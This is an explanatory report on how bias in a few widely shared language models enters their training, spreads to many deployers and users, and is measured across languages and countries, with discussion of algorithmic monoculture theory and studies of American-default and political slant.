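# Bias spread by a single widely used AI model: how it travels, why its source is hard to trace, and what audits and corrections achieve

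## How one model comes to serve many countries and sectors, and where bias can enter it

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are services that run on such models. Few organisations can make a competitive model, so most others rent or adapt one. A bank might use one for its help desk, and a software firm might use one in a product that ranks job applicants.

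If a shared model leans towards the laws of one country or the opinions of one social group, that lean can appear everywhere the model is used at once, and the people who encounter it can seldom tell where it came from. Researchers call a systematic lean a bias, though the word has a definite meaning only once someone says what the output should have been. In this field, a deployer is an organisation that uses a model, or a product built on one, to serve people or make decisions about them. A downstream system is a product built from a model by writing instructions for it, training it further or copying it.

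### How developers make a model

Commercial developers publish little about their methods, so the clearest view of how a model is built comes from a fully open one. In late 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released its Olmo 3 models with their data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, but the sequence of steps is broadly the same, as far as outsiders can tell.

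The raw material for training is the web. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers must then choose which pages to keep, and even a rule that ignores the pages' content can introduce bias. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) proposes choosing pages by how central they are in the web's network of links, and acknowledges that this risks under-representing regions and languages whose sites have fewer links between them.

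The team then filtered the documents. Its rules removed spam, very short pages and repetitive text, and a language classifier discarded every document without English text, so the model learns about most countries from what people write about them in English. These filters left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A second classifier then scored each page for quality. As examples of good text, the team gave it questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, along with collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, so pages that resemble those score well. Filters trained instead on Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit tend to keep text from wealthy, educated and urban areas, according to a survey of the field, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 filtering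 methods and found that most keep mainstream English more readily than African American Language. Neither result concerns the Olmo 3 filter in particular.

The developer then sets the proportions of each topic in the training data. The Olmo team trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture of topics, and scored them all on a set of benchmark tasks. For each task they fitted a regression that predicts the score from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. The choice of tasks therefore decides which mixture wins, and the team got different mixtures when they used task sets that stressed question answering, mathematics or code. The mixture they selected sharply raised the share of science and software pages, and the team attributes a slight loss on general-knowledge tests to that emphasis. None of the task sets focused on a subject such as family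 law across many countries.

In pre-training, the model adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts this mixture well. Olmo 3's mixture contained 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 76.1% of them from Common Crawl. At this step, developers also decide how to design the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compared 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms and found that public tokenizers generally cut the American form into fewer pieces. All ten models tested also predicted the American form more easily, even where both forms had the same number of tokens.

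Developers call the result a base model, although the open web is no longer the only thing that shapes it. Olmo 3's base models were trained on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, more than half of it from datasets that the team labels synthetic, mostly text that other models wrote or rewrote.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It starts with example answers, and it matters who writes them. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step, the team used about 2.3 million examples, with most of the answers written by two Chinese models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The team then deleted examples whose reasoning contained an excess of Chinese characters or "Chinese political values". They evidently thought that the new model could learn a source model's politics along with its mathematics. A filter like this catches only what its designers thought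 to look for, and in this case American researchers decided which values counted as foreign.

Developers next train the model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, often by people. The Olmo team instead took the preferred answer from a large Qwen model, also from Alibaba, and the rejected one from a much smaller Qwen model, on the theory that the new model would gain skill from the contrast. If the two Qwen models also differ in attitude, the new model could learn to favor the larger one's attitudes. A last stage rewards answers that pass an automatic check or get a high score from a model acting as judge, and the choice of judge could also introduce bias.

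The company that puts the trained model into a product writes a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message. A single line in that prompt can determine which country an answer is about. *DiSCo* (2026), a method for measuring cultural preferences, includes a question about what people usually have for breakfast, with eggs, porridge, soy milk and toast as the options. One version gives no context, another adds that the user is in West Java, and a third also includes a request for a locally appropriate choice. If the company leaves such a line out, the country depends on the training data.

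Menus and settings also contain assumptions. Nayeem and Rafiei noticed that ChatGPT and Claude offer "English (US)" as a primary English setting, and looked for the same preference at earlier stages of development. American forms outnumbered British ones in all six pre-training corpora they examined and in all 21 post-training datasets, where American forms made up 76% of the matched occurrences. Spelling is a mild case, but it shows that a bias can enter at more than one point. Several steps may each be enough to produce it, in which case it has no single source.

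### How one bias reaches many users

The simplest route is direct use of one service. OpenAI's head of consumer products said in an interview that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported that the Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August. The two figures are not comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month is counted in the monthly figure but missing from most weekly ones.

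For market shares there are two partial measures, both of which appear in a report by 林 (2026), in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*.

| Service | Share of traffic to generative-AI websites, October 2026 (Similarweb) | Share of AI assistant apps, end of May 2026 (Sensor Tower) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 55.7% | 46.4% |
| Gemini | 24.2% | 27.7% |
| Claude | 11.5% | 10.3% |

Three companies account for more than nine-tenths of the web traffic. The leader's position is less secure than this suggests, because its share of the app market had fallen below half for the first time, and Claude's share of web traffic was only 2.3% a year earlier. Similarweb's figures exclude phone apps, and the figure of a billion Gemini users excludes the AI mode in Google Search, which has a billion monthly users of its own. Brand shares are only a rough guide to how many people depend on the same model, because a brand can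 run several models or use the same one as other brands.

That happens through business access, in which a company sends its customers' text to a developer's model and shows the reply under its own name. Every client uses the same weights (the model's learned parameters), and only the prompt and the surrounding software differ. A person who gets similar answers from an insurer's assistant and a travel agent's may take them for two independent opinions. The shares above exclude this traffic. Governments may also be clients. Nayeem and Rafiei cite an OECD finding that 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area of government, though that covers AI of every kind.

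Some developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, publish the weights of their models. Anyone can download the weights, fine-tune them (train them further on their own examples) and release the result under a new name. The original developer cannot correct copies that others control. Fine-tuning changes some of a model's behaviour and leaves the rest, so each copy has to be tested to find out how much of the original bias remains.

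A bias can also pass between models through text, when one model is trained on another's answers. Olmo 3 was trained on answers from DeepSeek R1 and the Qwen family. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models that Ettinger and colleagues used for comparison, by training Alibaba's Qwen weights on R1's answers, so it could inherit bias from both the weights and the text.

Finally, two unconnected developers can produce models with the same bias because they trained on the same web pages. Most developers include a web crawl that overlaps with Common Crawl, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. This shared data could make separate products fail the same people. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine commercial systems for text, images and speech between 2020 and 2022. All the systems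 for a task got the same cases right or wrong together more often than the researchers' baseline predicted. The researchers had no information about the training data, so they could not say whether shared data caused the overlap or whether some cases are just hard for any system. The possibility of a shared cause still matters to deployers, because a company that switches suppliers gets different weights but probably still gets a model trained on Common Crawl data.

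### What counts as bias

If someone asks a model in Indonesian what the legal drinking age is and it answers 21, the answer is correct for Indonesia, according to WorldAtlas' *Drinking Ages Around The World*. But 21 is also the legal drinking age in the United States, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the Indonesian rule or defaulted to the American one.

The question concerns a default, which is what a model assumes when the user does not name a country or a legal system. The standard for a factual default is the local fact. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, use this very example to explain why counting American answers is not enough, and they define the bias towards the United States as a difference:

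$$B_{US} = P_{\text{obs}}(A_{US}) - P_{\text{exp}}(A_{US})$$

The observed term is the share of questions in which the model's response includes the American answer. The expected term, which is subtracted from it, is how often that answer is also correct in the countries where people speak the language. If a model asked about the drinking age in Indonesian answers 21, the question contributes 1 − 1 = 0, because 21 is also the local age. In Japanese, where the local age is 20, the same answer contributes 1 − 0 = 1. Only an average over many questions means much, and on average nearly all of the 32 models tested give the American answer more often than it is correct locally.

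No statute settles whether Indonesia should lower its drinking age, and Mor-Lan and colleagues leave such questions of value out of their measure. A model's answer could be judged against the spread of opinion in a survey of Indonesians or against an even-handed account of the arguments. A model cannot always meet both standards, because an answer that accurately reflects lopsided public opinion is not even-handed. Readers therefore learn very little from a finding of "political bias" unless they know which standard the study used.

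Finally, suppose that two people ask the original question in identical words, one under a typically Muslim name and the other under a typically Balinese Hindu one. Both are correctly told that the age is 21, but only the first also gets a lecture on abstinence. The fault is unequal treatment, which neither a fact check nor an opinion survey would reveal. The test for it is a matched pair, two cases that differ only in an attribute that should make no difference. Researchers who study hiring systems use matched pairs of CVs in the same way.

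These standards can conflict. A good factual default changes with the user's country, while equal treatment requires that the answer not change with the user's religion. A model trained to ignore everything about the user would do well on matched pairs but badly on local facts.

### Why the source is hard to trace

Attribution means finding which data, training stage or design decision caused a bias that a test has detected. It is difficult because companies disclose little about their training data and because a model does not record what it learned from each document. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was 40, compared with 58 a year earlier under an older set of criteria, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Companies that release model weights do not necessarily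 disclose more, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Without provenance, the record of where the data came from and how the developer filtered and mixed it, an outsider cannot list the possible causes of a bias. Disclosure rules can fix this, but they would not show which documents caused a particular answer. Olmo 3's training data is already public, but its pre-training mixture contains 3.87 billion documents, all of which adjusted the same set of parameters. An answer of 21 might rest on thousands of American pages, a few English-language guides to Indonesian law, something DeepSeek R1 wrote during post-training, or all of these. Better tracing methods would help, but they need access to the data.

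## Theory: what changes when many decision-makers share one model

If one firm uses a flawed hiring tool, the people it wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, but if every firm uses the same tool, they may be rejected everywhere. Researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one pest can destroy a region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Most of the theory uses hiring as its example, and most of it concerns errors of any kind, not just those that favor a country or a group.

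### Why a more accurate tool can lead to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even without the kind of rare disaster the farming analogy suggests, and even if it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, which neither firm can see. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, or it can use a ranking from an outside vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate on average, but two firms that use it get the same list, whereas their own staff would make independent mistakes. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available on its list.

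A simplified example with invented numbers shows how firms that share a more accurate algorithm can still miss the best candidate more often. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. A ranking puts the outstanding candidate first or, by mistake, last. Each firm's own staff make that mistake 20% of the time, and the algorithm makes it 10% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they both miss her whenever it errs, which is 10% of the time. If both rely on their own staff, whose errors are independent, she goes unhired only when both staffs err, which is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

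The firms will still choose the algorithm. This is the average value of a firm's hire in each case:

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 7.40 | 7.20 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.70 | 7.25 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore use it and get 7.25 each, when they could have had 7.40 each by both relying on their own staff.

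The general proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a firm's own staff. If the rival uses that algorithm, the firm does better with its own staff, because whoever hires second gains more from an independent ranking than from the next name on a list whose top candidate has already been hired. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm, so at some accuracy in between it is indifferent. At that accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or its own staff. But a firm using its own staff would do better if the rival also used human staff, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore gain if both gave up the algorithm. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it, but the total value of the hires is still lower than if both used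 their own staff.

The proof assumes that an independent ranking helps whoever hires second and that a weaker rival leaves better candidates behind. Both assumptions hold in some standard models of noisy ranking, but not all. Under the well-known Plackett-Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are mostly small. In one example with two firms the loss is about 4%, and in another with three the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. Losses can be much worse if a bad hire costs a firm more than the person produces, since a total that would have been positive can then turn negative. The loss also grows when firms have no choice about sharing. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms and compares one shared set of scores with independent scores. A strong candidate needs only one firm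 to rate her highly, so independent scores give her many chances while a shared score gives her one. As the number of firms grows, a market with independent scores ends up hiring almost nobody but the best, provided that very large errors are rare.

### Measuring whether the same people lose everywhere

An applicant cares less about the average quality of hires than about whether every employer will turn her down. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it outcome homogenisation when the same people get a bad result from every deployer, and they measure it with a ratio:

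$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ deployers fail the same person})}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of people whom deployer $i$ fails. The denominator is how often all the deployers would fail the same person if their decisions were independent, so a ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. A "failure" can be defined as a mistaken decision or as any rejection. The choice matters because some applicants, such as a would-be lawyer who has not passed the bar exam, should be rejected everywhere.

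Suppose five employers each reject 40% of applicants. If they decide independently, about 1% of applicants (0.4⁵) are rejected by all five. If they share one model and one pass mark, they all reject the same 40%, about 39 times as many. A 40% rejection rate is realistic, since *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 41.8% in one vendor's records. The paper also found that more applicants were rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

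The ratio is hard to compare across settings. If the five employers each reject 90% of applicants, independent decisions already leave 59% rejected by all five, and using one model for every decision raises the ratio only to about 1.5. Total dependence on one model can therefore give a ratio of 39 or 1.5, depending on how selective the employers are.

Using different models does not make decisions independent either. In a simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently.

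### Why asking more models does not remove a shared bias

A deployer worried about one model's bias might consult several and combine their answers. Whether this works depends on how much of their error the models share. Write the error of model $i$ as $b + u_i$, where $b$ is the part that all the models have in common and $u_i$ is an independent part that averages zero, with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $k$ answers then has

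$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Averaging more models reduces their independent errors but not the bias they share. Suppose a charity asks several models for a family's monthly food costs in some country, and all of them lean towards American prices, so their estimates are 30 dollars too high on average. Each model also has an independent error of about 40 dollars. One model is then typically off by 50 dollars (the square root of 30² + 40²). Averaging 16 models reduces that to about 32 dollars, and adding more can't bring it below 30. The independent error of the average has fallen from 40 dollars to 10, which gives the charity more reason to feel sure of a figure that is still about 30 dollars too high.

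Real models may share only part of their bias. For that case, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judges' biases. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Their random noise, by contrast, falls to 0.29 of a single judge's.

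Voting sometimes has a similar limit. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a majority vote's error stays above a fixed minimum, however many voters are added, exactly when something the voters share can make them more likely to be wrong than right. Otherwise, correlation only slows the improvement from adding voters. For example, if most models default to American law when asked in Japanese about the drinking age, each extra vote makes the wrong answer of 21 more certain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%, because models that were wrong usually picked the same wrong option.

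Whether a quirk counts as shared depends on which models are on the panel. One supplier's quirk is part of $b$ if all the models come from that supplier, but mostly part of $u$ if they come from ten different suppliers. A mixed panel can therefore dilute one company's post-training choices, but not a bias that all ten companies picked up from the same web pages.

A developer can sometimes train several models on a single dataset that don't all fail the same person. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that this depends on why the first model failed. Training often involves random choices, and if those caused the failure, retraining on the same data can help. If the data contains nobody like that person, every model may fail them however many times the developer retrains, and the remedy is more data. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of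 including nobody from a group that makes up one in a thousand people. With 5,000 records, the chance falls below 1%.

### The case against the worry

The most thorough attack on these arguments is *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), by the philosopher Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan, a co-author of the 2021 model. They argue that sharing an algorithm need not exclude more people from work. The example with the ratio of 39 assumes that each employer rejects 40% of applicants whatever the others do. Nearly everyone is then accepted somewhere when employers decide independently, which implies that using different software creates more jobs. If the number of jobs and applicants is fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm.

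They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that hire one person each. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and any given candidate comes last and misses out in two of them, a chance of one in three. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of orders, and the candidate misses out in 12 of them, again one in three. Sharing a ranking does change who misses out. In Peng and Garg's market, a shared score leaves more strong candidates without a job, but everyone who is hired gets their first choice, because the firms all want the same people.

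This is a good objection to reading the ratio as a count of unemployed people. It is weaker for early screening, where sharing a model can reduce the number of people a human ever considers. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, which is fair if jobs are all that matter.

The objection also depends on places being limited, and often they aren't. Its proponents themselves give film awards as a counterexample, since every jury can honor the same actor, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. Answers to questions are an even clearer exception. If one model gets Indonesian family law wrong, it can misinform everyone who asks, and nobody else gets a better answer as a result, because the supply of correct answers isn't fixed.

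Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared system's mistakes may go undetected forever. An algorithm that always picks whoever looks best gets no new information about the people it underrates. In their simulations, several separate algorithms were better at finding the best option than one shared algorithm of the same quality. They answer that a shared system can be designed to explore, for example by giving extra credit to candidates about whom it has little data. They doubt that employers would want such a rule, because each employer would bear the risk of an experiment that mostly helps others, but they point out that large online platforms already run such experiments.

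Hedden and Raghavan also propose pooling every firm's estimates into one shared score. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, the pooled score selected better candidates than either separate scores or an ordinary shared score. But the simulated firms made independent errors, which is the case in which averaging works. Pooling would not remove a bias common to all the firms, and Hedden and Raghavan question whether it is practical.

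Two of their other points seem stronger. Human recruiters are not independent either, since many underrate people with foreign accents, so the system the algorithm replaced also had a shared bias. And discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in hundreds of separate ones, at least for someone with access to it.

### How large the loss can be, and how far its measurement can be trusted

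*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg) shows that the damage in the hiring model is limited. If each firm chooses the ranking that suits it best, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would achieve, for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings.

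The proof compares the best arrangement with the actual one. In the actual arrangement, earlier firms may already have hired some of the people whom the firms would hire in the best one. If the people already hired account for at least half of the best arrangement's value, the firms have secured that half. Otherwise, more than half of that value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and the firms could expect at least that much by switching rankings. Since none of them wants to switch, they must already be getting as much.

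A guarantee of half is weak comfort, because it leaves room for large losses. It also requires that no candidate has a negative value and that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as the wrong one. A biased ranking can break the second requirement. If the right order may be only $(1-\delta)$ times as likely as the wrong one, the best arrangement can be better by a factor of up to

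$$1 + \frac{1}{(1-\delta)^2}$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, the factor is about 2.6, so the guarantee falls from 50% of the best total to 39%. If the bias has no limit, there is no guarantee. The theorem covers only the total, so a market could satisfy it while shutting out the same people every time.

It is hard to measure whether models agree too much, because the answer depends on how much agreement we should expect. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. But suppose half of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each independently gets 60% of the rest right. They will then both be right or both be wrong on 76% of questions, although neither has influenced the other and they share no flaw.

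Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, made this kind of correction with 72 models and about 14,000 questions. Once they adjusted for question difficulty, most of the apparent excess agreement shrank, and some turned slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough account of why questions are hard can explain away any agreement. The homogenisation ratio is open to the same criticism, since a high value may mean only that some applicants are weak by any reasonable standard.

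The correction can also hide real correlation between models. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the correlation seemed to vanish, because a question that all the models got wrong looked hard. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. Monoculture is therefore hardest to measure when all the models in a test share the same errors. If they all assumed American law, for example, questions about Japanese law would look difficult.

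Some measurements of bias avoid this problem. Mor-Lan and colleagues' test for American defaults, for example, compares each answer with the local fact, so it doesn't have to assume how often independent models would agree.

### When a shared error becomes a bias against a group

In the 2021 model, mistakes fall on candidates at random, and Peng and Garg state that their results do not address racial or socioeconomic bias. Deriving group bias from shared error requires the further assumption that the shared part of the error is worse for some groups than for others.

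Suppose applicants come from two groups of equal size, and five employers each reject 30% of group A and 50% of group B, but otherwise decide independently. They all reject the same person 0.2% of the time in group A and 3.1% of the time in group B, so a moderate gap at each employer becomes a thirteenfold gap overall. If two of the five instead lean equally hard against group A, the figures are 0.7% and 1.1%. With a single shared model, they are 30% and 50%. The gap is then smaller in proportion, but far more people in both groups have nowhere to go. (These figures keep the rejection rates fixed, which Hedden and Raghavan would dispute for hiring.)

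Bias seems to vary a good deal among human employers. Bommasani and colleagues cite an American field experiment in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant could hope to find a fairer employer. A shared model would make the bias more uniform, and that would be an improvement if the model were fairer than the average recruiter.

Sharing a biased model does not always make exclusion more likely. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if every available algorithm ranks one group or another at the very bottom, sharing one is certain to shut a group out, while a mixture might leave jobs for members of every group. If no algorithm is that extreme, a shared one cannot shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could, through an unlucky combination of rankings. Which case is closer to reality depends on how biased actual models are, and on whether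 models from different companies are biased against the same groups.

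## Tests of what models assume in different languages and countries

How much harm a shared model does depends partly on whether other companies' models have the same biases. Researchers can test this without access to weights or training data by asking many models the same questions in several languages and comparing the answers.

### Which country's facts a model assumes

Mor-Lan and colleagues measured American bias with LocQA, a set of 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number, the shape of a stop sign and the number of seats in parliament. Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and found the correct answers for 49 places where people speak one of those languages, for a total of 2,156 answers. The questions never name a country, and the annotators avoided words that would reveal one. The Hebrew version uses a general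 word for parliament because "Knesset" could only mean Israel's. Each of the 32 models received only the question and could answer at any length.

In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses on average, although it was correct locally only 26% of the time. The average bias is therefore

$$B_{US} = 0.50 - 0.26 = 0.24$$

Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. A low score may only mean that a model gave few definite answers, American or otherwise. About 18% of responses contained no answer that the researchers could count, and models that gave definite answers less often tended to score lower. When the researchers excluded those responses, the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

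The American answer can appear in several ways, some much worse than others:

| What the response did | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added the American answer to the correct local one (intrusion) | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for an international dialling code, a model lists +82 for Korea but also +1 for the United States |
| Chose the local option that matches the American one (selection) | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model answers 911, which is right in Mexico and wrong in Spain |
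| Replaced the local answer with the American one (erasure) | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gives the date of the American one |

These are shares of all responses, before subtracting the overlap that would occur anyway, so they add up to more than 24%. Over half of them are intrusions. A Korean reader who sees both the +82 and +1 country codes loses little, but the measure counts that response the same as one about the wrong country's constitution.

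The bias was strongest on questions about government and infrastructure (0.30) and weakest on questions about law (0.05). The law score is weak evidence that legal advice would be less biased, because the category has only three questions, on jaywalking, paid vacation and pepper spray. The question about the drinking age is in the government category.

When several countries share a language, the model also has to choose between them. Mor-Lan and colleagues measure this for each country $c$ with a ratio:

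$$B_R(c) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(c)}{P_{\text{exp}}(c)}$$

The ratio divides the country's share of all matches between the model's answers and correct local answers by its share of the correct answers in the dataset. A ratio below 1 means the country's facts come up less often than they should if every country counted equally. In Spanish, the models over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States (which the dataset counts as a Spanish-speaking country) and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favored France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

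Favoring large countries may not be a fault, because a model that has to guess will be right for more people if it guesses Mexico rather than Honduras. The preference was also mild, since a country with ten times as many speakers had a ratio only about 0.19 higher. Small countries get less than an equal share of attention but far more than a share proportional to their population. Still, a Honduran who gets an answer about Mexico is misinformed, and a model could avoid that by asking where the user is.

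Mor-Lan and colleagues used another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide which answers each response contained. Researchers in this field often use language models as judges because people can't read tens of thousands of responses, but a judge can have biases of its own. The risk looks small here, because human checkers agreed with 92% of a sample of 80 judgements, and an OpenAI model given the same job produced almost identical bias scores.

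The researchers also compared about 12 open models with their own base versions, giving both the same three neutral examples (one was 2 + 2) to show the base models what an answer looks like. In every family, the version trained to follow instructions had the larger American bias. It also listed more answers per question, and models whose lists grew more had larger increases in American bias (a correlation of 0.95). Part of the increase comes from the measure, which counts any mention of the American answer, so a response that covers five countries has more chances to include it than a response that covers one. But this doesn't explain why the extra country was very often the United States.

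Naming the country in the prompt removes the ambiguity, but models still sometimes give the American answer. Among models that got more than 70% of these questions right, the more accurate ones made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their errors were American answers. This suggests that as models improve, the American default is slower to disappear than other kinds of error.

### How the language of a question changes a political answer

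LocQA covers only facts. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) measured political balance without deciding what a balanced text looks like. They asked 11 models to write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favor of a position, such as environmental policies, ten against it and ten that were supposed to be neutral, for a total of about 74,000 passages.

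Software then converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple classifier learned to tell the passages in favor from those against. The classifier scored the neutral passages on a scale from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case in favor). The average of these scores is the model's neutral point for that topic and language. Because the model wrote both sides itself, the researchers did not have to define left and right.

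The neutral point moved a good deal when the language changed, so the models were not consistent across languages. Of the systematic variation in neutral points, language accounted for 62%, topic for 26% and the choice of model for only 12%. Someone who switches from English to Thai can therefore expect a bigger change in the slant of a "neutral" text than someone who switches suppliers. However, no language leaned the same way on every topic. Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic, so a developer could not correct it with a single adjustment for each language.

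Systematic variation makes up only 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences between the ten prompts for each combination of topic, language and model, which varied in genre, subtopic and wording. Language explains about 7% of the total variation, and the choice of model between 1% and 2%. A single answer, including the kind people post online as proof of bias, is therefore almost no evidence of a model's politics.

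The 11 models also showed similar patterns, although they came from nine developers in five countries. The average pattern of ten models correlated at 0.61 with the pattern of the eleventh. This looks like the shared error that switching suppliers or averaging several models can't remove.

The translations could also explain the differences between languages, because all the models received the same ones, produced by Claude Opus 4.7. If the Thai phrase for "regarding" sounds slightly approving, every model's neutral passages in Thai could shift in the same direction. An automatic check flagged a possible reversal of meaning in 29 of the 225 translated words that set the stance. To see how much wording matters, the researchers compared prompts that used different synonyms within one language. Changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163, changing the language by 0.284 and changing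 the model by 0.085. Wording might well account for some of the language effect, but to account for all of it, translation would have to move the neutral point more than swapping synonyms does. The study has no second, independent translation, which would help to settle the question.

The classifier is also imprecise. Its scores for single passages correlated with human ratings at 0.31 to 0.37, while two human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.64. Agreement was much better for averages over a topic, and the researchers base their conclusions on those averages.

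In a second test, a judge model compared the passages for and against each position and marked 14.5% of the pairs as uneven in quality or helpfulness. The uneven pairs were mostly about gender, immigration and climate change, and in all 11 models most of them favored the passage supporting the position. The overall rate depends heavily on the judge. Three judges from different companies rated from 86% to 97% of pairs as even-handed, but gave the same results for which topics were most uneven and which side was favored. As in the first test, a deployer who switched models would change the amount of bias but not remove the pattern.

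### Whether a model reflects its maker

The title of an earlier study suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. Few real users would give a chatbot a questionnaire, so they instead asked each model to "tell me about" 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a separate conversation, they showed the model its own description of, say, Edward Snowden, and asked what the writer probably thought of him, from very negative to very positive. They averaged the ratings over figures with similar politics, such as supporters of the European Union or critics of China.

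Both the language and the maker's region affected the ratings. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably, while Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini rated figures associated with equality and sustainability more highly than xAI's Grok did, and Alibaba's Qwen was more favorable to Europe and the United States than Baidu's model was.

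Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes, because the developers disclose too little, so their study doesn't show that these companies put their own ideology into their models. Models from one region may resemble each other because they were trained on similar text, are subject to the same laws, or were designed to be that way. And since each model rated its own writing, some of the differences may come from how the models read descriptions rather than how they write them.

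Buyl and colleagues also decline to call any of the models biased, because they consider neutrality itself a cultural and ideological idea. They think a variety of leanings may be healthy, and worry more about a few models dominating a country or language. On this view, the shared pattern that Amayuelas and colleagues found is more troubling than the gap between Gemini and Grok.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Buyl and colleagues included Arabic and Russian specialist models and asked about figures whom governments disagree about. Amayuelas and colleagues tested mostly general-purpose models, none of them Russian or Arabic, on broad topics such as public transport and health care. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025), a small study of models from South Korea, China, Japan and the United States, suggests that the subject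 matters. When asked for plain facts about "your country", the models usually gave the answer for the country associated with the question's language. In English, an early Qwen model gave the American answer 56% of the time and the Chinese one 9%. On territorial and historical disputes in East Asia, the models' national origin had more influence, especially when their own country was involved. This evidence is weak, because the study covered only four disputes and its models were small and are now old.

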